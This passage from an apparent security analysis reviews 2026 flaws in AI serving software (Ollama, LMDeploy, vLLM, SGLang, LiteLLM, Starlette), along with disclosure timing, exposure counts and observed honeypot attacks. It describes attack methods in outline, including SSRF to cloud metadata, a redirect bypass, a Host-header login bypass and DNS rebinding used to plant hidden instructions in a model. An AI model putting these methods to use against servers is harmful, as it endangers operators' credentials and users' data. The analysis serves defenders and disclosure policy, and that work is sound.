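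One warning came out in the meantime, but it misinformed operators. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April, describes a flaw with the same cause and the same method of extracting data. It credits a different researcher, Jeremy Brown, who used AI to find the flaw, and it has a different number, CVE-2026-5757, but the two numbers very probably refer to one flaw. CERT/CC had notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did, and had received no statement from it. So eight weeks after 0.17.1 came out, CERT/CC wrote that no patch was available. Its advice to restrict uploads was sound, but the note gave operators no reason to upgrade.

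The error then spread. MITRE's record for the second number lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, so a scanner relying on it would not flag a server running 0.16. IONIX (2026), a company that sells monitoring of internet-facing systems, was still telling readers on 26 June that no fix was available. One sentence in the February release notes would probably have prevented the confusion.

### The Windows updater

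On 27 January, a few days before Cyera's report, the security firm Striga told Ollama about two flaws in its Windows app. The app downloads new versions in the background and installs them without asking. The function that should have checked each download's digital signature always returned success. The app also used text from the update server's reply to choose where to save the download. Together, the flaws would let anyone who controlled that reply put a program of their choice in the Windows folder whose programs run at every login.

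Striga wrote to Ollama's published security address and never heard back, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. A maintainer contacted at a personal address acknowledged the message once, then stopped replying. After five weeks CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, took over coordinating the disclosure. It published the flaws while they were still unpatched on 29 April, two days after Striga's 90-day deadline.

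Striga's co-founder, Bartłomiej Dmitruk, told Help Net Security that an attacker on the network would need a forged certificate, so Hartmann's warning that hostile hotel or conference Wi-Fi would be enough for an attack seems too strong. The other routes he named were a foothold on the victim's computer and a break-in at Ollama's update servers, which would be the worst case because so many Windows apps would accept the file.

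Ollama has since fixed both flaws. A developer merged the fix on 11 May, and it shipped in version 0.23.3. The release notes describe it as "harden update flows" and again don't mention security. CERT Polska (2026) confirms the flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 but says it did not test others. Hartmann lists versions up to 0.23.2 as affected, so upgrading to a version just above 0.17.5 is not enough. The newest release in Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) is 0.40.17, dated 21 November, and any recent version includes both this fix and the one for Bleeding Llama.

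Some Windows users may have missed the fix. Striga advised them to turn off automatic downloads, and those who never turned them back on have to download the fix manually. According to Ollama's notes, version 0.17.1 also will not update itself to 0.17.4. People who promptly installed 0.17.1, which closed the Bleeding Llama flaw, could therefore still be running it, with its faulty updater.

Other reports to Ollama have gone badly too. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that lets strangers crash the server. The initiative, which Trend Micro runs, reported the flaw in May 2025 and published it, still unfixed, in July 2026. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* covers ten flaws in llama.cpp, the open-source engine on which Ollama and many similar tools build. Five of them, including the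 two most severe, had no patch when Cyera last checked.

### How many servers can strangers reach?

Cyera said about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet but gave no method or source. The Hacker News reported the figure as "over 300,000".

Scanning companies send a request to a very large number of internet addresses and record those that answer as Ollama does. The total depends heavily on how long they scan. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counts every address observed over 293 days. Of these addresses, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. More than half of all the addresses were on telecom networks that include home connections, where a computer's address can change, so the same machine may have been counted several times.

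Decoy servers, or honeypots, also inflate the totals. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found that more than 70% of the Ollama hosts in one Amazon network were each running 49 or more services, which is odd for a real server but typical of a honeypot. Removing hosts with more than 45 services halved the count. A scan of only Ollama's usual port would also miss real servers, since more than a quarter of the servers Censys found were on other ports.

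The search tool also affects the count. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) found 22 times as many servers as the security company Cisco Talos had found with the same Shodan search seven months earlier. It attributes part of the rise to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and a Rapid7 scan reported in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) give two more snapshots. All of these companies sell security products or scan data.

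| Count | Date | Method | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | one day | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | published January 2026 | all addresses seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | snapshot | about 12,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | same search as Talos | over 25,000 |
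| Cyera | May 2026 | not stated | about 300,000 |
| Rapid7, cited by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | snapshot | 7,675 |

None of the snapshots comes near 300,000. Cyera may have counted all the addresses seen over a long period, or used a loose search. A better guess for any single day is between 8,000 and 25,000.

Most of these counts don't record software versions, so they still don't show how many servers have the flaw. Censys got answers to its test questions from only 1,500 of its 10,600 servers, but the rest may also be vulnerable, because Bleeding Llama needs only the upload function, not a model that answers.

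Internet scans also don't detect servers inside company networks. Cyera's worst case is a firm whose 10,000 employees use Ollama on such a server as their internal chatbot. Any employee, or an intruder with access to one employee's computer, could use the flaw to read colleagues' conversations.

Counts of AI servers in general have the same weaknesses. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 open AI endpoints of all kinds, 2% of which asked for a login. Intruder, a security company, searched public certificate records for names beginning with "ai." or "llm." and found just over 2 million hosts. That method can find servers that a port scan misses, but it selects hosts by name alone, and only a scan can show which of them are open.

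### Why the local-only default fails

SentinelLABS, OSV and Hartmann all say that a normal Ollama installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting. Cyera is wrong to say that such an installation listens on every network by default. People have good reason to change the setting, because a machine with a powerful GPU is expensive and a team will want to share one. Once they do, anyone who can reach Ollama can use it without logging in.

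Cyera's description does fit servers set up with Ollama's standard Docker recipe. Cornelißen explains that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall, does not protect these servers because Docker routes traffic around the firewall. The remedy is to add the local address 127.0.0.1 to the port setting, though Docker versions before 28.0.0 still let other machines on the same local network connect.

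Other software can also override the default, even if the user never changes Ollama's network setting. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes how NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, exposed Ollama beyond the local machine on Windows. A malicious web page could then reach Ollama by DNS rebinding, the technique used against Ray, and give a model hidden instructions that would affect every later conversation.

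Operators often don't notice when outsiders access their open servers. Rapid7 read the model lists of the 7,675 servers in its study and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (54.8%). On 3,091 servers, somebody had left marker entries with names such as "beacon", and some markers from June were still there in November. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to sensitive files, including password files, which shows that the intruders wanted those files but not that they got them.

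None of this proves that anyone used Bleeding Llama. That attack also creates a model on the server, so it could leave an entry in the list, but the attacker could delete it. The scanning company Pentest-Tools reports on its undated page *Ollama < 0.17.1* that the flaw is not in CISA's KEV catalogue.

Criminals can profit from an open server without exploiting a software flaw. Pillar Security, another security company, described a service that searches for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tests the quality of their answers, and sells access at a discount, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). An operator can stop this by closing the port, but not by upgrading.

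### Notices from national authorities

Chinese authorities warned about open Ollama servers in March 2025. SentinelLABS and Censys later found just over 30% of the hosts they counted in China, more than in any other country. The share was about 14% in LeakIX's February 2026 count and about 15% in Rapid7's November count. The difference between the SentinelLABS and LeakIX figures probably comes from method rather than progress, since they were published only weeks apart, and SentinelLABS and Censys added up addresses over more than nine months while LeakIX took a snapshot. Measuring the warning's effect would require counts made in the same way before and after March 2025.

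ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) passed on Cyera's findings on 7 May, including the doubtful figure. The page's counter shows 746 views. CERT Polska's notice probably did more good, because it gave the Windows flaws their CVE numbers and ended a three-month silence. Ollama's fix came 12 days later, though nobody has said the notice prompted it.

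These notices are not legally binding. Cornelißen mentions one relevant legal duty in the EU, where operators must in principle report unauthorized access to personal data within 72 hours of discovering it. An operator who doesn't know that an old version leaked memory is unlikely to discover such access.

### Fixing quietly

The argument for fixing a flaw without announcing it is that attackers can use an advisory to find the flaw, and can act within hours if the advisory is detailed. Nobody has publicly reported an attack through Bleeding Llama in the weeks between the fix and the notice. This is weak evidence that silence worked, because many operators of open servers did not notice even the markers that intruders left in plain view.

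The flaw was also poorly hidden. Ollama's code is public, so anyone who read the changes could see a new check on the size of the data. Two researchers, one with the help of AI, had reported what looks like the same flaw within a week of each other, so others could have found it too.

The lack of a security notice hurt the operators who most needed the fix. Ollama's desktop apps normally update themselves, but most of them accept only local connections and were never open to this attack. A shared Linux server or a Docker container gets a new version only when somebody decides to install one. The release notes for 0.17.1 listed web search and some new models, which gave those operators little reason to interrupt a working service.

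Ollama's developers seem more likely to have handled the fix like any other change and left the announcement to someone else than to have meant to hide anything. Ollama asked Cyera to apply for a CVE number, which would be a strange request from a project that wanted secrecy.

Ollama's maintainers could have said in one line of the release notes that the update fixed a serious security flaw and that anyone running a shared server should install it at once, then published the details a few weeks later. This would have alerted attackers that the changes were worth reading, but it would also have given operators nine more weeks of warning. Many operators would still have ignored it, since Xu and colleagues found that very few open Ollama servers were ever upgraded in place. The line would mainly have helped organisations where somebody reads release notes, and those are probably the ones running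 Ollama for a whole department.

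## LMDeploy: an attack within 13 hours of the advisory

Unlike Ollama's developers, who did not tell users that they had closed a security hole, the maintainers of LMDeploy, another inference runtime, published a detailed advisory in April 2026. It named the file, the function and the missing check, and included a sample request that would exploit the flaw. Half a day after the advisory entered GitHub's global database, someone sent a request with the same model name and target as the sample to a decoy server belonging to Sysdig, a company that sells detection of attacks on cloud systems.

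### An image address that nobody checked

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves text models and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Before version 0.12.3, it had the same request forgery flaw as the Ferry example. The server fetched pictures from any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's network. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5. The advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026) reproduces, lists two default settings that made the flaw worse. LMDeploy listened on every network the machine was on, and it did not require an access key.

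The internal address most valuable to an attacker is usually that of the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine temporary credentials for the wider cloud account. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), machines that serve vision models often have broad access to stored models, training data and sometimes other accounts.

It is less clear whether an attacker could have read those credentials. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, who also reported some of the SGLang flaws, found this one. In his demonstration, dated 4 February, the vulnerable function contacted a listener on the tester's machine. This proves that the server would fetch an internal address, but not that the attacker would receive the reply. LMDeploy would also have tried to open a list of credentials as an image. An attacker could more reliably have mapped the internal network, since Sysdig notes that error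 messages were enough to confirm that a port was open.

### When the clock starts

Sysdig counts 12 hours and 31 minutes from disclosure to attack, taking disclosure as the moment GitHub published the advisory in its global database. Other starting points give very different intervals. The table adds the release time from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, and the publication time and CISA assessment from the official CVE record, MITRE's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026).

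| Event | Time in April 2026 (UTC) | Time until the first attempt (22 April, 03:35) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0.12.3 released with the fix | 8 April, 03:36 | 14 days |
| Advisory on the project's own page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| CVE record published | 20 April, 20:29 | 31 hours 6 minutes |
| Entry in the US National Vulnerability Database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
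| Advisory in GitHub's global database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| CISA's first assessment of the flaw | 21 April, 17:52 | 9 hours 43 minutes |

Sysdig leaves out the project's own advisory because such notices are hard to search across GitHub. That makes sense for measuring how long most defenders had, but less so for measuring how quickly attackers move, since an attacker interested in AI servers needs to watch only a few dozen projects. Sysdig also set up its decoy shortly after the advisory "went live", apparently meaning the entry of 21 April. If so, the decoy couldn't have recorded an attack in the three days before that.

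How much warning operators had depended on what they followed. Those who installed every new release at once had two weeks, those who followed the CVE feed had about 30 hours, and those who relied on Dependabot had at most 12 hours. GitHub's review took three days in April, but by September the typical wait had grown to weeks, so an attacker who read project pages could now learn of a flaw long before anyone waiting for GitHub's alert. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026) shows that Python's own advisory database listed the flaw on 13 July, 12 weeks after GitHub did.

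Press coverage caused a smaller problem. The Hacker News (2026) listed versions 0.12.0 and earlier as affected, but GitHub's data include 0.12.2. A reader who ran 0.12.2 could have concluded that they didn't need to upgrade.

### Eight minutes on a decoy

The session consisted of ten requests from one address in Hong Kong. In the first, the attacker told the server to load an image but gave it the address of the metadata service. Two minutes later, the attacker tried to reach Redis, a data store that applications often run beside a model. The attacker then had the server contact an outside service that logs incoming connections, which would confirm that the machine could reach the internet. The attacker also requested a list of LMDeploy's functions.

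Next the attacker tried a function that disconnects the processes sharing the work of a large model. The request didn't specify a process to disconnect, so it would probably have done nothing even on a real server. The attacker used the last three requests to look for a MySQL database and web services on the same machine. The session took eight and a half minutes.

Sysdig interprets some of this activity as the work of a skilled operator using scripts, but the evidence for that is weak. The three final probes were 17 to 19 seconds apart, which is slow enough for a person typing by hand. Sysdig also suggests that the attacker switched between two models because some models refuse suspicious inputs. But the only request it lists that names the second model contained no image, so the attacker may have been checking which models the server had.

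The observation has other limits. Sysdig saw one attacker on one decoy, and the attacker's IP address may have been a proxy or a rented machine. Nobody has named a victim, and Sysdig gives no count of real LMDeploy servers exposed to the internet. Sysdig also sells threat detection, and its post recommends its own rules, which it says would detect requests to exactly the addresses the attacker tried. This commercial interest probably affects its interpretation more than its log, because it published the times and targets of the requests. The Hacker News overstated the evidence when it reported that "active exploitation in the wild" began less than 13 hours after public disclosure. The flaw had been public for three and a half days by the time of the attack, and the only known target was a decoy.

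Even so, somebody tried to exploit a new flaw in a fairly obscure runtime almost at once. LMDeploy had 7,798 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like, and Sysdig puts that at about a tenth of the figure for vLLM or Ollama. Running a less popular program evidently did not give operators much more time. They also could not have relied on the KEV catalogue, an official list of exploited flaws, for a warning, because Sysdig found no entry for LMDeploy there.

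Sysdig told operators to upgrade to 0.12.3, or else to strip image addresses from incoming requests or switch vision models off. It also recommended replacing any cloud credentials that an exposed server had held, and limiting which addresses an inference server can contact. Its most useful advice was to accept only the newer version of the metadata service on Amazon's cloud, which gives out credentials only to a program that has first obtained a token. LMDeploy's image loader cannot make the type of request needed to get that token, so the flaw can't yield credentials on a machine set up this way.

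### How fast are attackers in general?

VulnCheck's data suggest that an attack within a day or two is common but not typical. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, about 116, that evidence dated from the day of the CVE record or earlier, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from CVE record to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, which Garrity describes as in line with 2024 and 2025, although the number of published CVEs had grown sharply. AI products accounted for 28 of the 495, and VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of those.

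These figures count from the date of the CVE record, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the reality is more complex. LMDeploy's advisory, for example, was public two days before its CVE record.

The Zero Day Clock, a website that Sysdig cites to support its account of LMDeploy, gives a much more dramatic measurement. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports the site's main finding, that the mean time to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. But the site isn't independent support, because its creator, Sergej Epp, is Sysdig's security chief. According to Resilient Cyber, the site uses 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, and its median time to exploitation was 771 days in 2018 and 84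 days in 2021. The mean and median for 2021 can both be right, because a few very long delays raise a mean far more than a median.

Zero Day Clock measures the time from a flaw's appearance in the National Vulnerability Database to the earliest time in any of its exploit sources. When the exploit came first, it counts the gap as zero in its medians. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) objects that the site doesn't clearly define an exploit, which could mean a rough demonstration, reliable attack code or an actual attack, and these appear at different times. The blog also points out that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws in 2018, so early attacks from that period are probably missing and the old gaps look longer than they were.

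Recent gaps are also likely to look too short because a flaw published in 2026 cannot yet have a gap of two years. If someone first attacks it in 2028, it will enter the data only then. Any measurement grouped by year of publication will therefore show very short gaps for the latest year. Garrity's median partly avoids this because it covers every flaw found to be exploited in a given period, however old the flaw was. The site's forecast has the same problem, since it fits the data with the curve a·e^(−b(year − 2018)), which heads towards zero when the trend is falling.

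Attackers seem to have become faster, but by less than the Zero Day Clock implies. The median doesn't help an operator much, because most published flaws are never known to be attacked, a few are attacked within hours, and the operator has to guess which kind a new advisory describes.

### How much an advisory should give away

Sysdig argues that an advisory as specific as LMDeploy's is in effect a prompt, because anyone can paste the file name, the cause and the vulnerable code into a commercial language model and ask for an exploit. The company says it has repeatedly seen attacks on little-known products within hours of an advisory, even though no public exploit code was available.

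LMDeploy is a poor example of that argument because the attacker didn't need an AI model. Sysdig says no proof of concept existed on GitHub or in any major exploit collection, but the advisory has a proof-of-concept section with a complete sample request. The attacker's first request named the same model and the same target as the sample. Copying seems more likely than coincidence, although the metadata service is the standard target for request forgery and LMDeploy is known to serve that model. US agencies had already noticed the sample. CISA's assessment recorded that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* tags the advisory as an exploit.

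The usual argument against withholding details of a flaw is that it doesn't work. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the maker and the finder try to withhold them. Defenders usually lack the resources for the same analysis, and they tell the team they want more information. Project Zero therefore considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix. LMDeploy's patch was public by 8 April, and an experienced reader could have worked out the flaw from its new check on image addresses.

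This is a good argument for naming the file and the cause, but a much weaker one for printing a working request. Project Zero defends publishing its demonstration code partly by arguing that attackers almost always need to do substantial further work before they can use it. It also says that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little extra work, such as design or logic errors. LMDeploy's flaw needs little extra work because the whole attack is a single web request.

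Defenders would have lost very little if the advisory had left out the sample request. An operator needs the affected versions, the condition for an attack (a vision model that strangers can reach) and a way to block it. People who write detection rules need to know that the server must never contact internal addresses. Maintainers of similar runtimes need the cause, as the ShadowMQ case showed. LMDeploy's maintainers may not have deliberately included the sample, since the advisory contains Stepansky's test output and email addresses and looks like a private report published more or less unedited. Ecosyste.ms lists no security policy file for the project.

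### Waiting a month before publishing details

Project Zero delays publishing technical details to give users time to install fixes. Until 2020 the debate was mostly about how long makers should have to write a patch. That year the team tried publishing every report on day 90, whether the fix had come early or late, hoping that makers would patch sooner and leave users more time. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported no significant shift. Since 2021 makers have had 90 days to release a fix, and if they meet that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

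Willis conceded that withholding the details for an extra month makes it harder for defenders to assess their own risk, decide which patches to install first, test whether a patch works, look for variants of the flaw and write detection rules. Anthropic has adopted a similar wait for flaws that its models find. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the wait at 30 days after a patch in most cases, but allows it to be shortened or extended. According to VulnCheck, the wait was 45 days in the earlier version. VulnCheck complained that another passage committed Anthropic to releasing details as soon as a patch was out. The current text still has both passages, though they are compatible if "details" for defenders means less than "full technical details".

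A 30-day rule would have delayed publication of LMDeploy's sample request until 8 May, so the attacker of 22 April would have had to write one. That isn't hard for this flaw, so the delay might have slowed a competent attacker by only hours or days. It would have helped more against people who try whatever they can copy. The benefit also depends on operators upgrading within the month, which few did in the study of open Ollama servers. They also need to be told promptly that the release fixes a security flaw, which took LMDeploy's maintainers ten days.

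Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing a way to give notice of flaws earlier. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, with no technical detail. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed new reports to Apple with deadlines in January 2027. The notices are meant to help companies that build on other people's software, and Project Zero accepts that they bring some unwelcome attention to makers who have no such customers.

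The team reasons that announcing a flaw in a particular product helps attackers little, because all complex software contains flaws. That holds for an operating system but is doubtful for a small runtime, where an attacker could have an AI model search the whole codebase once a notice confirmed that it contained a flaw.

### What the published detail was good for

LMDeploy's repair soon proved incomplete. The new check examined the address a user supplied, but LMDeploy then followed redirects to other addresses without checking them. An attacker could supply a harmless-looking public address that redirected LMDeploy to an internal one. The repair suggested in the April advisory had the same gap.

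George Chen reported the flaw to the project through GitHub on 12 June and got no answer. Chen made it public after 36 days, and a fix was in the source code two days later, according to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026). The flaw affected every version up to 0.14.0, and no release contained the fix when OX wrote. VulnCheck issued the CVE number, and MITRE's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026) dates the record to 21 July. OX called the project's silence of more than 30 days "simply unacceptable" and Chen's publication of a demonstration poor practice.

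Nobody has said whether Chen used the April advisory. But Willis lists checking whether a repair is complete as one use of detail, and this is easier when the cause is public. Operators who had followed Sysdig's advice on the metadata service or outgoing connections also had some protection against the second flaw. Those who had only upgraded had to act again, and at first there was no new release to install.

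### Redactions in a study of serving systems

Academic researchers face the same choice. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer built for vLLM and SGLang. A fuzzer feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. This one sends timed sequences of ordinary requests from several users, because some faults appear only when requests overlap.

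A changed answer doesn't prove a fault, since two words may be almost equally likely. The fuzzer therefore replays a suspicious sequence with the randomness switched off and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It dismisses the case if the original token y is still among the top candidates and L(y′) − L(y) is below a small tolerance, where y′ is the new token and L is the log-probability in the replay. It treats a larger gap as evidence that the server, rather than chance, changed the answer.

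The team reports 15 potential flaws. Developers confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. The team's breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven fail to keep users' data apart, four slow other users down, and two crash or halt the server. In one test, another user's request changed the answer to a school arithmetic problem from 87 to 63 in all ten trials, with no warning to the user. In another, a single client repeatedly sent vLLM one permitted type of request for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 of the other users' requests began to receive an answer, and their median wait was 18.8 seconds instead of about 12 milliseconds.

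Zhao and colleagues describe these effects but withhold the request that corrupts answers and the parameters that cause the slowdown. They say they will release recorded sequences and reproduction scripts only after disclosure is complete, and only where appropriate. Some of the redactions also kept the paper anonymous for peer review. They apply this policy unevenly. The appendix on a crash in SGLang gives the number, size and timing of the requests in enough detail that a skilled reader could try to reconstruct them. The team's fuzzer, which reviewers could access, found that crash in about two minutes on one GPU. Once the fuzzer is public, withholding the recorded sequence may do very little to protect SGLang's users.

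The redactions also leave operators less able to protect their systems. Someone who runs vLLM for many customers would want to know which parameter to limit so that one customer can't stall the rest, but naming it would reveal much of the attack. LMDeploy's maintainers had an easier choice, because they could have told operators to block internal addresses without publishing the request that reached those addresses.

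## LiteLLM and Starlette: what operators must do beyond installing the patch

Operators of LMDeploy could close its first flaw by upgrading, but operators of LiteLLM in 2026 had to do more. LiteLLM is an AI gateway that stores the keys to a company's other AI services, and anyone who copied those keys before an upgrade could keep using them afterwards. One of its flaws was also more dangerous than its advisory had indicated, because a flaw in Starlette, the web framework beneath LiteLLM, let attackers bypass the login that the advisory assumed they would need.

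### What a gateway holds

A company that buys models from several providers can install LiteLLM as a gateway and give each team a "virtual key" that works only there. LiteLLM checks the key, applies the team's limits and forwards the request with the company's real provider key. The company can change providers without rewriting its applications, but the real keys all sit in one database that the gateway must be able to read.

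According to *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), written for Sysdig, a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's model service. LiteLLM does not restrict its virtual keys to particular IP addresses by default, so a stolen key works from anywhere.

Attackers are already targeting LiteLLM. Microsoft (2026), which sells security software, investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attackers had probably entered through the exposed gateway. It lists several known flaws as possible routes but does not settle on one. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports sustained attacks on decoy servers, including LiteLLM ones, with tools adapted to the internals of each program.

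### March: the malicious releases

On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, somebody published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM on PyPI, the index most people install Python packages from. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. Neither came from BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained code to collect passwords, cloud credentials and login keys for other machines, and send them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also included a file that Python runs automatically, so it could steal from a machine even if nobody had started LiteLLM there.

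PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the problem to PyPI, writes that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots buried it in junk comments. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled the maintainers' accounts. For a few hours, users could not rely on the project's own page for news of the attack.

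The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran whenever BerriAI built a release. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer trace the theft to it in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system did not specify a version of Trivy, so it picked up one that attackers had tampered with. Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing steps, where it could read BerriAI's long-lived PyPI password.

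This attack hurt people who upgraded promptly. Those who stayed on 1.82.6 were safe, as were those who used the official Docker image, which specifies the exact version of each dependency. BerriAI replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Dholakia and Jaff reassured users that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in, but the version in use at the time contained a flaw that allowed such an attack.

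Brandefense, a security company, reports that attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0, in October. If so, the March repairs did not keep them out permanently.

### Three flaws in LiteLLM

LiteLLM checks each caller's key by looking it up in its database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 put the submitted text directly into the database query, so a caller could send text that the database would treat as instructions, an attack called SQL injection. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-42208 without a valid key because the flaw was in the key check.

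Sysdig recorded the first attempt on 26 April. The attacker went directly to the three database tables that hold secrets and ignored those listing users and teams. When one table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation, which Clark takes as a sign that the attacker had read the project's code or had help from a language model. Clark saw no attempt to use a stolen key and names no victim.

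Clark counts 36 hours from GitHub's global listing to that attempt, but the project's own advisory had been public for more than five days by then. The National Vulnerability Database published its entry 12 days after the attempt, according to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue the same day and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act.

The command flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in the LiteLLM feature that lets users test a connection before saving it. These connections link models to outside tools through MCP, a common standard. The test accepted a command and ran it on the gateway's own machine. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), the test required a valid key but did not check whose key it was. Any employee with an ordinary virtual key could therefore take over the gateway.

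INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes a flaw in how LiteLLM handled invented keys on its MCP interface. After rejecting such a key, LiteLLM could fall back to a route meant for a different kind of login, which gave the caller an empty user record and let the request through. A stranger might then use any tools the company had connected.

| Flaw | Made public | Fixed in | First known attack | CISA listing | Federal deadline |
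|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208, database | 20 April on the project's page, 24 April in GitHub's global database | LiteLLM 1.83.7, out by 20 April | Attempt on 26 April | 8 May | 11 May |
| CVE-2026-42271, commands | 20 April according to Horizon3.ai, 25 April in GitHub's global database | LiteLLM 1.83.7, out by 20 April | No date published | 8 June | 22 June |
| CVE-2026-48710, Starlette's "BadHost" | 22 May | Starlette 1.0.1, 21 May | No date published | 2 September | 16 September |
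| CVE-2026-59822, authentication | June according to Corgea, 8 July in INCIBE's record | LiteLLM 1.84.0, out by 8 July | No date published | 2 September | 16 September |

The September dates come from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the June disclosure date comes from Corgea, a security vendor. For some of these flaws, CISA's listings are the only public sign of attacks. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* found no details of the attacks that led to the June listing.

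### How BadHost changed the meaning of an advisory

A web request carries a path, which identifies the page or function the caller wants, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette ran the function that the path identified, but it also rebuilt the full web address from the Host header and the path. Many programs checked that rebuilt address to decide whether the caller needed a key. A caller could put a single misplaced character in the Host header and make the rebuilt address look like a public page while Starlette ran a protected function.

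The security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw on 27 January while auditing vLLM, according to SecWest's *BadHost*. X41 told Starlette's maintainer on 4 February, and a proposed patch was ready on 1 March, but the fixed version did not come out until 21 May. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the flaw arises from how several programs interact. The web server passes the header along unchanged, Starlette trusts it, and the programs built on Starlette trust the address it produces. InfoQ also reports that Anthropic's Mythos missed the flaw.

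Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, confirmed that BadHost let a stranger reach LiteLLM's connection test without a key. Its *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* dates the discovery to 1 June. Combining flaws in this way is called chaining. The April advisory had described a danger from people who already held a key, so operators who trusted their staff could reasonably have delayed the upgrade. After May, delay was no longer reasonable for any gateway that strangers could reach.

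Brandefense reports a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8 for the command flaw, which assumes the attacker has an ordinary account. If the attacker needs no account, the formula given earlier produces 9.8, or "critical". Horizon3.ai rates the chain at 10.0, presumably because it also counts damage to connected systems.

The published record does not reflect this. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), last changed on 28 October, still describes "authenticated command execution" and gives a score of 8.7 under the newer CVSS version 4, calculated for an attacker with a low-privilege account. The score is correct for the flaw in isolation, which is how CVSS normally rates flaws, but an operator who deals with "critical" flaws first would have given this one too low a priority.

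Starlette's own advisory rated BadHost 6.5, or "moderate". SecWest and OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) both argue that this badly understates the harm to programs built on Starlette. OSTIF, which organises audits of open-source software and managed vLLM's, still defends the maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, who fixed the problem for thousands of projects while dealing with many other reports. In *CVE-2026-48710*, Trylesinski complained of "a barrage of negative press".

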